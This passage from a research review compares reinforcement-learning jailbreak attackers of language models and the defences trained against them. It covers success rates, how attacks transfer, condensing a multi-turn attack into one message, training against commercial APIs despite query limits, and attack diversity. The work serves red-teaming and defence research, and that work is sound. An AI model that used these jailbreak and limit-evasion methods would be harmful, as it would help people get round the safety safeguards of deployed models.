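| TRACE | Last reply, with credit divided among turns | Yes | ASR@1, stops at success | HarmBench classifier, with two others as a check | At most five turns | About 4 hours, plus a preliminary run |
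| MJ | Every reply | Yes | ASR@3, any turn | A different classifier from the one used in training | 1.67 turns on average when it succeeds | — |
| SEMA-Auto | Last reply, plus labels for when to stop | Yes | ASR@1, last reply | At least two judges, including the HarmBench classifier | 2.7 to 3.7 turns on average | — |

Success rates can be ranked within a single experiment. The next table does this for the main comparisons, but its rows should not be merged into one ranking.

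| Experiment | Conditions | Results in order |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Four targets, three test sets, three attempts | TROJail 86.2%, X-Teaming 73.1%, MTSA 67.3%, ActorAttack 65.8%, Siren 47.1% |
| *Not All Turns Matter* | Three targets, three test sets, one attempt | TRACE 85.0%, TROJail 70.0%, Siren 64.8%, X-Teaming 38.4%, ActorAttack 36.6%, Crescendo 28.7% |
| DialTree study | Twelve targets, HarmBench, one attempt, any turn | DialTree 81.5%, X-Teaming 37.3% |
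| MJ study | Four targets, three test sets, three attempts, any turn | MJ 98.3%, SEMA 86.6% |
| SEMA-Auto study | Five targets, AdvBench, one attempt, last reply | SEMA-Auto 82.6%, SEMA 74.5% |

The MJ row omits TROJail because that study's figure for it, 86.23%, exactly matches the average Xiong and colleagues reported and is apparently not a new measurement.

TROJail beat X-Teaming in the two experiments that included both methods, by 13 points with three attempts and by 32 with one. It also beat ActorAttack in both experiments. TRACE's ranking is less certain because it beat every baseline in its own experiments but fell well behind SEMA on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the SEMA-Auto experiments.

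## How much do training and extra turns add, and do the gains carry over?

Even if the published success rates are accurate, they may not show that trained attackers have learned a strategy. A trained attacker may have had more attempts than the attackers it was compared with, started from a stronger base model, or faced a target that was easy to jailbreak. A capable model with good written instructions might do just as well without any training.

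Several results support this view. Chouldechova and colleagues achieved high success rates just by repeating requests unmodified, and changing the base model shifted SEMA-Auto's success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 18 points. In the TRACE experiments, an untrained Qwen attacker did about as well against Qwen2.5-7B as X-Teaming, which uses several agents. The combined attack in MT-JailBench also showed that prompted attacks can be improved.

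If the sceptic is right, a trained attacker should do little better than the same model before training, or than another model that is well prompted. A conversation of several turns should succeed no more often than several single-turn attempts, and attacks should succeed less often against stronger targets.

### Trained attackers and their starting points

Comparing a trained attacker with its own base model rules out a stronger base model as the explanation for any gain, but the gain may reflect greater willingness to write attacks rather than greater skill. An attacker that has merely stopped refusing to write attacks will look much better than one that still refuses.

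SEMA-Auto's first training stage nearly separates the two effects, because it makes the attacker willing to attack without teaching it much about what works. The attacker learns from all its own plans, whether or not they succeed, and only 13% do. Feng and colleagues tested attackers built on three base models after this stage and again after reinforcement learning. The table gives average one-attempt success rates on HarmBench over four targets.

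| Base model of the attacker | First stage only | Both stages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 6.4% | 78.3% | 71.9 points |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 38.5% | 86.0% | 47.5 points |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 44.8% | 87.7% | 42.9 points |

Reinforcement learning also makes the choice of base model less important. On the HarmBench classifier, the gap between the weakest and strongest attackers narrows from 38 points to 9. A stronger base model still helps under the stricter LLM classifier, where the fully trained attackers reach 43%, 57% and 66%. Some of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from better decisions about when to stop.

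The DialTree experiments support the same conclusion, with reinforcement learning more than doubling the attacker's average success rate. Guo and colleagues also tried a smaller base model. In a reduced training run, a 3-billion-parameter attacker averaged 64.5% over three targets and an 8-billion-parameter one 78.5%. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the larger attacker reached 51.2% on the same targets, so the smaller attacker did better with reinforcement learning than the larger one did without it.

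DialTree also gained on hard targets. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate by 53 points on the six commercial models and 36 points on the six open-weight ones. On GPT-OSS-20B, a resistant model, the rate rose from 3.0% to 53.5%.

### Trained and prompted attackers under one protocol

In the SEMA-Auto study, Feng and colleagues ran trained and prompted attackers against the same five targets and scored them with the same judges. All the trained attackers in the table were trained against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows one-attempt success rates on HarmBench, counting only the target's last reply. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in the last column, was the hardest target for prompted attacks.

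| Attacker | Trained | Five targets, HarmBench classifier | Five targets, LLM classifier | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto | Yes | 82.2% | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| TRACE | Yes | 67.9% | 37.0% | 30.2% |
| SEMA | Yes | 67.4% | 43.9% | 43.4% |
| X-Teaming | No | 52.2% | 36.2% | 37.7% |
| Crescendo | No | 42.8% | 24.0% | 30.8% |
| TROJail | Yes | 40.4% | 18.9% | 10.7% |

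SEMA-Auto and SEMA beat both prompted systems in every column. The other two trained attackers provide weaker evidence that training helps. TRACE leads X-Teaming by 16 points under the HarmBench classifier, which was used in its training, but by less than 1 point under the LLM classifier. TROJail, which Feng and colleagues trained with a 3-billion-parameter model, trails both prompted systems. X-Teaming beats both TRACE and TROJail on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

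SEMA-Auto's lead doesn't come from a larger model, since its attacker has only 7 billion parameters. X-Teaming planned its attacks with GPT-4.1 and wrote the messages with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, while Crescendo used GPT-4o. But the models behind those two methods are no longer strong by the standards of late 2026, and a current one might make a much better prompted attacker if it didn't refuse.

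DialTree outperformed X-Teaming even when X-Teaming had more attempts per request. On four targets, X-Teaming succeeded on 44.9% of requests with one attempt, 69.6% with three and 78.9% with five, while DialTree reached 85.1% with one. Guo and colleagues estimate that five X-Teaming attempts per request cost about $80 for each target, not counting the target's own replies. DialTree runs on a single 8-billion-parameter model and needs no paid service for the attack itself.

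### Do extra turns beat extra attempts?

If any reply can count as a success, a seven-turn conversation gives the attacker seven chances, so a fair comparison would give a single-message attacker seven attempts. If only the last reply counts, the earlier turns can help only by changing the context.

The most direct evidence comes from the original SEMA study, in which Feng and colleagues trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter attacker with limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 turns. They tested each version on one target, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with one attempt per request, and judged only the last reply. The success rate rose up to seven turns and fell at ten. They suspect that an attacker this small cannot reliably write good ten-turn plans. The total length of the text also rose up to seven turns and fell at ten, so longer attacks may work better partly because they contain more words.

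The same study includes Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to write single messages. It succeeded on 15.1% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1-mini, an older commercial model. Seven independent attempts would raise that to at most 68%, the rate if all requests were equally hard. SEMA reached 79.8% with one conversation of up to seven messages, a larger lead than extra attempts could explain. On the two open-weight targets, the same calculation gives Jailbreak-R1 at most 82% and 92%, above SEMA's 71% and 75%, so extra attempts might explain SEMA's lead there.

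Feng and colleagues also report that SEMA reached 96.8% against GPT-4.1-mini with five attempts, more than Jailbreak-R1 reached with 50 (93.5%). Because five conversations can contain up to 35 messages, the reduction in messages to the target is much smaller than the tenfold reduction in attempts. The two attackers also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of extra turns.

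In the DialTree experiments, the share of conversations with a fully harmful reply rose from 26.1% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth. Independent repeats of one message would not become more successful each time, so the growing context probably helps. But the 26.1% figure may understate what one message can do, because training over five turns puts little pressure on the attacker to succeed with its first message.

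The SEMA-Auto ablation still leaves room for doubt about how much extra turns add. Its attacker sent barely more than one message but earned nearly the same reward on its training target.

### Condensing a conversation into one message

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tested whether a successful multi-turn attack needs multiple turns. They took 537 successful jailbreak conversations by human testers and merged the tester's messages from each into one structured message, leaving out the target's replies. They call this method M2S, for multi-turn to single-turn.

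The condensed messages succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time across several language models, up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the original conversations, and used less than half as many tokens on average. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues had similarly found that moving a whole conversation into one message hardly changed their probe readings from inside a model. In the M2S experiments, the attacks worked even when the message left out the target's earlier answers.

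The evidence for a gain is stronger than the evidence for its size. Ha and colleagues condensed each conversation into a single message in three different ways, and their combined score keeps only the most harmful result, so any comparison using that score gives the single message three attempts and the conversation one. The original conversations were also at a disadvantage because the testers had written their later messages in response to a different model's replies.

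The experiment also used only attacks that had already worked. Human testers had found them over several turns, often by reading a reply and then trying something else. M2S therefore shows that a finished attack may not need a conversation, but it doesn't show that an attacker could have found the attack without one. A defence that checks only for suspicious escalation across turns will miss the same content in a single message.

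### Success on unfamiliar targets

The SEMA study measures transfer as the share of attacks successful on one model that also succeed on a second. Of SEMA's AdvBench attacks that worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 91.1% also worked on GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 77.0% for Crescendo.

SEMA's higher transfer score mostly reflects its higher overall success rate on the second model, GPT-4.1-mini. SEMA succeeded on 83.3% of all AdvBench requests against that model, and counting only attacks that had worked on Llama raised the figure by only 8 points. Crescendo's rate rose by nearly 29 points, from 48.5%. SEMA's overall success rate on GPT-4.1-mini is still useful evidence, because SEMA had never trained against that model.

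Results on larger and better-defended models seem to conflict. The table shows DialTree's average on commercial models next to SEMA-Auto's average on three strongly aligned models.

| | DialTree | SEMA-Auto, before direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
| Tested on | Six commercial models from 2024 and 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B and two newer commercial models |
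| Judge | GPT-4o | HarmBench classifier |
| What counts | Any of five turns | Last reply |
| Average success on HarmBench | 82.7% | 6.7% |

DialTree also succeeded on 89.5% of requests against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so a target's size alone does not prevent these attacks. The difference could come from the newer models' stronger safety training, the stricter way of counting successes, or differences between the attackers.

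Three attackers were tested on GPT-OSS-20B without having trained against it, which gives a rough check of whether their gains carry over to new targets. On HarmBench, DialTree had a success rate of 53.5%, a Qwen version of SEMA had 39.0% under the HarmBench classifier, and the MJ attacker had 1.2% when only the last reply counted. The tests used different judges and counting rules, but the wide range suggests that transfer depends on how the attacker was trained as well as on the target.

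The three strongly aligned models in the SEMA-Auto comparison also provide the best evidence for doubting that the gains from training carry over. None of the attackers trained only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a success rate above 19.5% on any of these models, under either judge or on either test set. TRACE did best of these attackers on HarmBench, averaging 12.6%, but Crescendo, which gives GPT-4o instructions and requires no training, averaged 23.7%. Crescendo also led under the LLM classifier, although at much lower rates (9.9%, compared with 3.4% for TRACE and SEMA-Auto).

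### Training against the target itself

Feng and colleagues concluded that an attacker trained only against Llama-3.1-8B could not jailbreak strongly aligned frontier models. They therefore trained SEMA-Auto separately against each of four such models, the three above and a fourth. Its average success rate on HarmBench was 59.6% with one attempt, 13.8 points above the previous best method. Under the LLM classifier, the average was 27.5%.

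The earlier best method was SEMA, which Feng and colleagues had also trained directly against each model. The 13.8 points therefore measure the difference between two training methods, while the gain from direct training is several times larger. But direct training does not guarantee success. TRACE, trained the same way, averaged 31.2% and learned almost nothing against one of the four models.

Training directly against a target requires repeated access to it, because the attacker has to try many conversations and see how each one ends. By a rough calculation from the published description, SEMA-Auto held tens of thousands of conversations with each target, or about 100 for every harmful request in the training set. An attacker that relies on transfer can train entirely on its own machines, so the target's provider sees nothing until the finished attack is used.

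A provider can make direct training slower and easier to detect. Each message may look harmless, but a customer who approaches the same harmful subject a hundred times in different ways leaves a pattern across conversations. Query limits would force the attacker to wait or spread the work over many accounts. The limits in place did not stop Feng and colleagues from training against commercial models through the ordinary APIs, but as Microsoft researchers they may have had more generous access than an unknown customer.

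These measures don't protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and query as often as they like. They also do little against prompted attacks, which need no training queries. But they give developers an advantage over outsiders, because a company can train an attacker against its own model without limit, including before release.

### Controls that would settle more

The SEMA, SEMA-Auto and DialTree studies leave out several comparisons, including one with a current frontier model prompted to attack with the same number of target queries as the trained attacker. A sceptic would want that comparison, and without it the studies show only that trained attackers outperform older prompted ones.

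The evidence on extra turns lacks a comparison between two attackers with the same base model and reward, one writing single messages and the other whole conversations, with both sending the same total number of messages to the target. SEMA's test of different turn limits comes close, but it gave the single-message version only one attempt. A further test could condense a trained attacker's successful conversations into single messages, as Ha and colleagues did with human ones, to show how many of those attacks still need several turns once they have been found.

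To compare transfer, researchers could run DialTree and SEMA-Auto on the same strongly aligned models with the same judge. They could also vary the number of training conversations with the target to test whether an attacker learns most of what it needs from the first thousand or only after tens of thousands. Providers need to know this to set query limits.

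## Do trained attackers find varied weaknesses?

An attacker can achieve a high success rate by exploiting many different weaknesses or only one. Reinforcement learning makes an attacker more likely to produce messages that worked before, so it may learn to keep exploiting the same weakness. Developers would then learn little from its successes, and a target trained to resist them might remain vulnerable to other attacks.

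### Equal success, unequal coverage

Suppose three attackers each succeed on 60 of 100 test requests. Attacker A always uses the same technique. Attacker B succeeds with ten techniques, six times each. Attacker C also succeeds with ten, but one of them accounts for 51 of its successes. The developer then fixes the weakness behind each attacker's most common technique, and the attackers do not adapt.

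| Attacker | Success rate | Techniques that worked | Success rate after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 0% |
| B | 60% | 10 | 54% |
| C | 60% | 10 | 9% |

*AutoPI* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, defines coverage as the share of techniques in a fixed list with which an attacker succeeds at least once. On a list of 20, attacker A covers 5% and attackers B and C each cover 50%, so coverage does not show the large difference between B and C. Coverage also grows with the number of successes, so *AutoPI* compares attackers at equal numbers of successes.

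A technique can disappear during training even if it works fairly well. Suppose an attacker starts by using two techniques equally often. One works 50% of the time and the other 40%, and each update raises the odds of choosing the better one by 10%. After 24 updates, the attacker uses the better technique about 91% of the time, so it rarely tests the weakness that the other one exploits. Its overall success rate has risen only from 45% to 49%.

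### Three runs that narrowed

In June 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that their closed-loop attacker settled on a narrow set of framings during GRPO training. They tried two methods that keep its word choices more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can express the same idea in many different words, so the researchers suggest rewarding varied strategies instead.

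In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce the loss of variety in November. Tava trained the attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, with GRPO, rewarding only success, and trained the target, Phi-4-mini, with DPO to refuse attacks that had worked. Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one target update per round. After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 AdvBench behaviours (harmful requests) kept out of training. Tava scored these attacks against the original target, so changes in the trained target did not affect the measured success.

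To measure variety, an embedding model converts each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Attacks with similar meanings have a small distance between them. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance between attacks on request $b$ after $u$ updates. The attack diversity retention (ADR) is the trained attacker's spread divided by the untrained attacker's:

$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

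In the second run, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last update, a retention of 0.60. The table shows results from separate checks with new attacks, and its success rates are for one attempt.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 4 rounds | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Retention after 8 rounds | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retention after 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
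| Success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success after 4 rounds | 42% | 4% | 35% |
| Success after 8 rounds | 92% | 38% | 58% |
| Success after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three attackers lost more than a third of their initial variety while becoming far more successful. In two runs, variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level within the first two updates before falling. Success dropped only once, in run 1 after round 8, by two of the 26 requests.

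Part of the decline comes from length, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer attacks tended to be closer together even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. That is still a loss, but the 95% intervals extended above 0.75, the threshold Tava had set in advance for the main measure.

The study is small and has a single author. The three runs share the same 26 requests, and Tava ended training after seeing the intervals fall below the threshold, so the final intervals may be too optimistic. All the attacks were single messages, so the result may not hold for conversations. Tava works at Microsoft, as does Bullwinkel's team, so a replication by outside researchers would be stronger evidence.

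### Where the narrowing starts

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) then compared three versions of the training, with one run each, to look for the cause.

| Version | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates | Successful attacks after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target also trained | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Target frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
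| Target also trained, smaller attacker updates | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner against a frozen target, but the first two versions ended at about the same level. Training the target seems to delay the narrowing without preventing it. Single runs can differ by chance, though. The first two versions had identical settings until the target's first update, but their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. The delay is still plausible because all four of Tava's runs with a trained target and full-size attacker updates had a retention between 0.70 and 0.89 after 12 updates.

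Tava attributes the narrowing to the reward, which depends only on whether an attack succeeds. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were more alike than the attacker's output as a whole. An attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded. This was true even when the target was frozen, so some patterns kept their advantage, and rewarding success would favour them. By the end, at least 80% of the training attacks in the first two versions began with the same four words.

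These are associations. Tava did not change the reward or measure whether an update made particular attacks more likely. The advantage of some patterns could also come from the judge's preferences rather than a weakness in the target.

### Rewarding variety

*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had already changed the reward in October. Its attacker writes the whole conversation in advance, as SEMA does, and learns from SEMA's score for the last reply. It also receives rewards for variety at two levels. A plan earns these only if its effectiveness score is above a set threshold, so the attacker gains nothing from a novel plan that fails.

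The coarse reward concerns strategy. A language model labels the strategies in each message, using a fixed list. Let $p_{i,k}$ be the share of strategy $k$ in plan $i$, and $\bar{p}_k$ its average share among the effective plans in the group. The main part of the reward is

$$R_i = -\sum_k p_{i,k}\log \bar{p}_k.$$

Suppose three of four effective plans use only strategy 1 and the fourth uses only strategy 2. The average shares are 0.75 for strategy 1 and 0.25 for strategy 2. Each of the first three plans scores $-\log 0.75$, or about 0.29, and the fourth scores $-\log 0.25$, or about 1.39. Training then favours the fourth plan even if all four worked equally well.

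The fine reward is for plans whose text differs from that of other plans, whatever their strategy. It uses distances between embeddings after removing the information that identifies the harmful request, because the distances would otherwise mostly reflect the topic. Song and colleagues found that two attacks on the same request had an average similarity of 0.72 if they shared a strategy and 0.65 if they did not. Attacks with the same strategy but different requests averaged only 0.35.

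The table shows success on AdvBench with ten attempts. The commercial figure is an average over two models the attackers had not trained against.

| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Two commercial models | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiBreak | 98.8% | 45.5% | 0.363 |
| SEMA | 97.1% | 25.7% | 0.174 |
| Crescendo | 85.8% | 26.9% | 0.259 |
| X-Teaming | 90.4% | 11.0% | 0.209 |
| TROJail | 65.8% | 6.7% | 0.340 |

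CoFiBreak's attacks are about twice as diverse as SEMA's and succeed about as often. On HarmBench, the two methods tie when given ten attempts, and SEMA leads by 2 points when given one. The tests on commercial models replayed finished attacks, which puts Crescendo and other attackers that read replies at a disadvantage because they could not adapt to those models' replies.

Attack success falls if the reward for variety is too strong or too easy to earn. The ablations used 30 HarmBench requests, with five attempts at each. They also used a different measure of diversity, so the last column is not comparable with the one above.

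| Version | One attempt | Five attempts | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoFiBreak | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| No strategy reward | 57.3% | 90.0% | 0.235 |
| No text reward | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.177 |
| Text reward without topic correction | 70.7% | 100.0% | 0.220 |
| No effectiveness threshold | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |

Removing the threshold produced the most variety and the least success. In a separate test, the team changed the weight of both variety rewards together. With five attempts, the attacker succeeded on all 30 requests at a low weight, on 28 at the weight used in the main experiments and on 22 at about twice that weight. A moderate reward reduces success only a little, although a small reduction would be hard to detect with only 30 requests.

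*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with a different reward. Training for variety slightly lowered the attacker's success on familiar kinds of task but raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, adding the variety term made training collapse.

Song and colleagues also counted the strategies that appeared in successful attacks, using a separate list of 397 strategies that was not used in training. For the same number of successes on three commercial models, CoFiBreak used on average about 1.8 times as many strategies as SEMA. The most common strategies differed between the commercial models, so an attacker that relies on few strategies could make one model look safer than another only because those strategies work less well on it.

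### Self-play and several targets

In self-play, attacker and target train against each other, and several teams report that this makes attacks more varied. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model in both roles. Its attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a frozen target. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker with the frozen target used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no single tactic in more than 30% of its attacks.

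This result may not conflict with Tava's finding that a trained target only delays the narrowing, because the two measures differ. Liu and colleagues compared attacks written from different starting prompts, while Tava's retention measure compares several attacks on the same request. Tava's follow-up also reports the distance between attacks on different requests, which fell from 0.232 to 0.136 with a trained target and to 0.124 with a frozen one. By this measure, the trained target left the attacker about 10% more varied, which is closer to the self-play result, although both attackers lost more than 40% of their initial spread.

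In the self-play experiments, an adapting opponent was also not enough to produce varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning the model wrote before each move, self-play produced the least varied attacks of the versions they compared.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) also found that self-play could fail to preserve variety. Their attacker at OpenAI mainly writes prompt injections, instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads. When trained against a single target, it often settled on a narrow class of strategies. The team says that training against many targets increased variety because the attacker had to look for each target's particular weaknesses.

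Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen targets. Attacks found against one target often failed against the others, so the attacker had adapted to its opponent. But an attacker with only one technique for each target would give the same result, so this doesn't show that the attacker found varied weaknesses in any single target. Wallace and colleagues also inspected repeated attacks on the same task and judged them diverse, but did not report a diversity score.

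### Do the measures agree?

The diversity measures give consistent results for some attackers but not others. Song and colleagues measured diversity on AdvBench in four ways, comparing attacks on the same request or across all requests, each with and without the topic correction.

| Attacker | Same request | All requests | Same request, corrected | All requests, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoFiBreak | 0.274 | 0.372 | 0.344 | 0.363 |
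| TROJail | 0.243 | 0.393 | 0.350 | 0.340 |
| X-Teaming | 0.267 | 0.383 | 0.212 | 0.209 |
| Crescendo | 0.221 | 0.408 | 0.236 | 0.259 |
| SEMA | 0.103 | 0.338 | 0.143 | 0.174 |

SEMA is the least varied of these five by every measure, but which one is most varied depends on the measure. The team has good reasons for recommending the corrected measures, but those measures resemble what CoFiBreak's training rewards. The strategy count is better evidence of CoFiBreak's lead because it uses an independent list.

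Tava's measures conflict too. In one of the three original runs, the mix of strategy families became more even while attacks within each family grew more alike. In the follow-up, the spread in meaning fell by almost half in two versions, but the overlap in three-word sequences hardly changed. Attacks on the same request shared few such sequences from the start, so that measure had little room to show a difference between them.

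Feng and colleagues measured how much the turns within one conversation differ. On AdvBench, the average score was 0.362 for SEMA-Auto and 0.218 for SEMA, but 0.809 for an untrained method whose messages carry little meaning on their own. This measure can show whether an attacker repeats itself from turn to turn, but not whether it holds the same conversation every time.

Most of these scores also include failed attacks. TROJail's attacks are varied but often fail in Song's experiments, and Tava's untrained attacker, the baseline for retention, failed on almost every first attempt. Its 20 successes fell into three strategy families, while the 5,616 successes from the last three updates fell into six. Rare families are much easier to find in the larger sample. A retention of 0.61 therefore does not mean that training reduced the number of weaknesses found by 39%, and the number may even have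 risen. To find out, researchers would have to compare equal numbers of successful attacks and have people check the strategy labels, which Tava did not do. They could also train a target to resist an attacker's most common technique and count how many of the attacker's other attacks still work.

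## Do trained attackers make the defended models safer?

Most researchers who train attackers justify the work by its use in defence. They use the attacker to train the target in three ways. The first is to collect a finished attacker's conversations and train the target on them, as the TRACE team did. The second is to alternate between updating the attacker and updating the target, so that each trains against a recent version of the other, as in MTSA. The third is self-play, in which both learn at the same time from the same exchanges, as in Self-RedTeam and OpenAI's GPT-Red. Papers on joint training usually call the target the defender.

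A lower attack success rate is weak evidence of a better defense on its own, because a model that refuses every request would also have a low rate. A good evaluation also includes attacks that were not used in training and measures whether the model is still useful and how often it refuses harmless requests. The usual test for such refusals is XSTest, which contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

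### Training on a finished attacker's conversations

TRACE's removal test identifies the turns that a successful attack depended on. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues reuse this information for defence. They label the decisive early turns as latent risk and the final turn as direct harm, and write a different kind of safe reply for each. They then train the target model to prefer these safe replies, including the ones given before the conversation becomes openly harmful.

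The team trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and compared the result with two earlier defences. SafeMT comes from the developers of ActorAttack, and MUSE-D from the developers of MUSE-A, another multi-turn attack. The table shows attack success rates.

| Defence | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | TRACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% | 62.2% |
| SafeMT | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% | 13.6% |
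| MUSE-D | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% | 29.3% |
| TRACE defence, final turns only | 17.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Full TRACE defence | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 9.0% |

(The published average for the undefended model is 58.6%, which doesn't match the three columns.)

SafeMT and MUSE-D each work best against the attack from their own developers, which suggests that a defence is partly specific to the attack it was developed with. The TRACE defence generalises better. It cut ActorAttack's success rate by two thirds and nearly eliminated MUSE-A's successes. It also helped against single-message attacks, reducing the success rate of DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, from 32.3% to 8.3%.

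There is much less evidence that the benefit comes from early intervention. Adding the early turns lowered the average attack success rate by only 0.6 points. The percentages fit a test of 159 requests per attack, which would make the difference three successes out of 477. He, Wen and colleagues also say that the defence avoids unnecessary refusals, but they support this with tests of knowledge, mathematics and science, and a model can do well on those while still refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The mathematics score fell from 86.5% to 84.5% and the science score rose from 34.2% to 35.6%.

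### MTSA's target after three rounds

In MTSA, Guo and colleagues alternated between training the attacker and training the targets, Zephyr-7B and Llama-2-7B. Each round used 600 harmful objectives and 1,000 harmless prompts. Before the first round, the targets produced few safe replies to learn from, so the team rewrote the targets' harmful replies using a safety instruction.

The table compares the targets before training and after three rounds. BeaverTails contains single-turn requests and CoSafe multi-turn ones. RedQueen is a multi-turn attack from another team, and MT-Bench scores the general quality of answers out of 10.

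| Test | Zephyr before | Zephyr after | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA's final attacker | 74.5% | 23.5% | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| CoSafe | 41.2% | 18.8% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
| BeaverTails | 24.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| ActorAttack | 43.5% | 12.5% | — | — |
| RedQueen | 57.5% | 19.5% | — | — |
| MT-Bench | 6.76 | 6.78 | 5.64 | 5.57 |

The targets became much safer against attacks from outside the training loop and lost almost none of their general ability. However, the two outside attacks may have been fairly similar to the attacks used in training. Guo and colleagues sorted existing multi-turn attacks into categories before writing the attacker's first examples, and they list both outside attacks, ActorAttack and RedQueen, among the sources of attack data.

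Guo and colleagues report contradictory results on wrongful refusals. In their main table, the XSTest score for wrongful refusals improved on both models, from 0.283 to 0.231 on Zephyr and from 0.340 to 0.252 on Llama-2. But in the text they describe a 5.62% increase in wrongful refusals as a trade-off for the added safety, and they do not reconcile this with the table.

Guo and colleagues also trained both targets with two earlier methods, HARM and MART. On CoSafe, the Zephyr versions trained with those methods gave harmful replies about 27% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the MTSA version. This comparison is fairer than the one using MTSA's own attacker, because only MTSA's target had been trained against that attacker. Neither comparison shows how much the alternation helped, because Guo and colleagues didn't train a target for three rounds against a fixed attacker.

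### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues released their self-play system, Self-RedTeam, in June 2025 and presented a later version at the ICML conference in 2026. One model plays both attacker and defender. Each attack is a single message, in which the attacker rewrites a request from a fixed collection that is half harmful and half harmless. The defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A classifier then judges the exchange, and the model learns from both roles.

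The theoretical argument for Self-RedTeam assumes a reward model that scores each exchange from −1 to 1, with 0 for a plain refusal. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender could always refuse, so its equilibrium score $v$ must be at least 0. The attacker cannot push the score below $v$ by sending a different message, so every possible message must score at least $v$, and therefore at least 0. Liu and colleagues conclude that the defender would answer every attack safely at equilibrium.

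The guarantee depends on the reward model, since an answer counts as safe whenever that model scores it as safe. It also applies only at the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say is hard to reach in practice. The theorem explains why they train both sides, but the evidence for the resulting models' safety comes from the experiments.

The most useful experiment compares self-play with training the same defender on fixed attacks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. Both trained versions were also trained on ordinary answers to preserve their conversational quality. WildJailbreak is a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and this test uses the disguised ones. The last column shows the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4o's.

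| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | DAN | Harmless prompts answered | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Training by self-play made the model safer than training on fixed attacks did on two of the three tests, and the two methods tied on DAN. The self-play model also refused slightly more harmless prompts. Its gain on WildJailbreak may be partly due to the test's similarity to the training requests, which came from the plain version of the same collection.

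Self-play reduced helpfulness more in other models. It cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 67.5% to 21.4%, but answer quality fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. In a Llama variant that had lost its safety training, self-play restored most refusals of harmful requests, but the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell from 99.2% to 80.6%.

X-Teaming was the only multi-turn attack tested. Its success rate fell from 88% to 62% on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 88% to 80% on the 7-billion one and from 76% to 66% on the 14-billion one. All six figures are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with a sample of 50 requests. If the sample was that small, the drops on the two larger models could be due to chance. PAIR, an attack that refines a single message, lost between 39% and 51% of its successes on the same three models. Training against single-message attacks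 therefore seems to carry over only weakly to conversations.

### Co-training with GRPO

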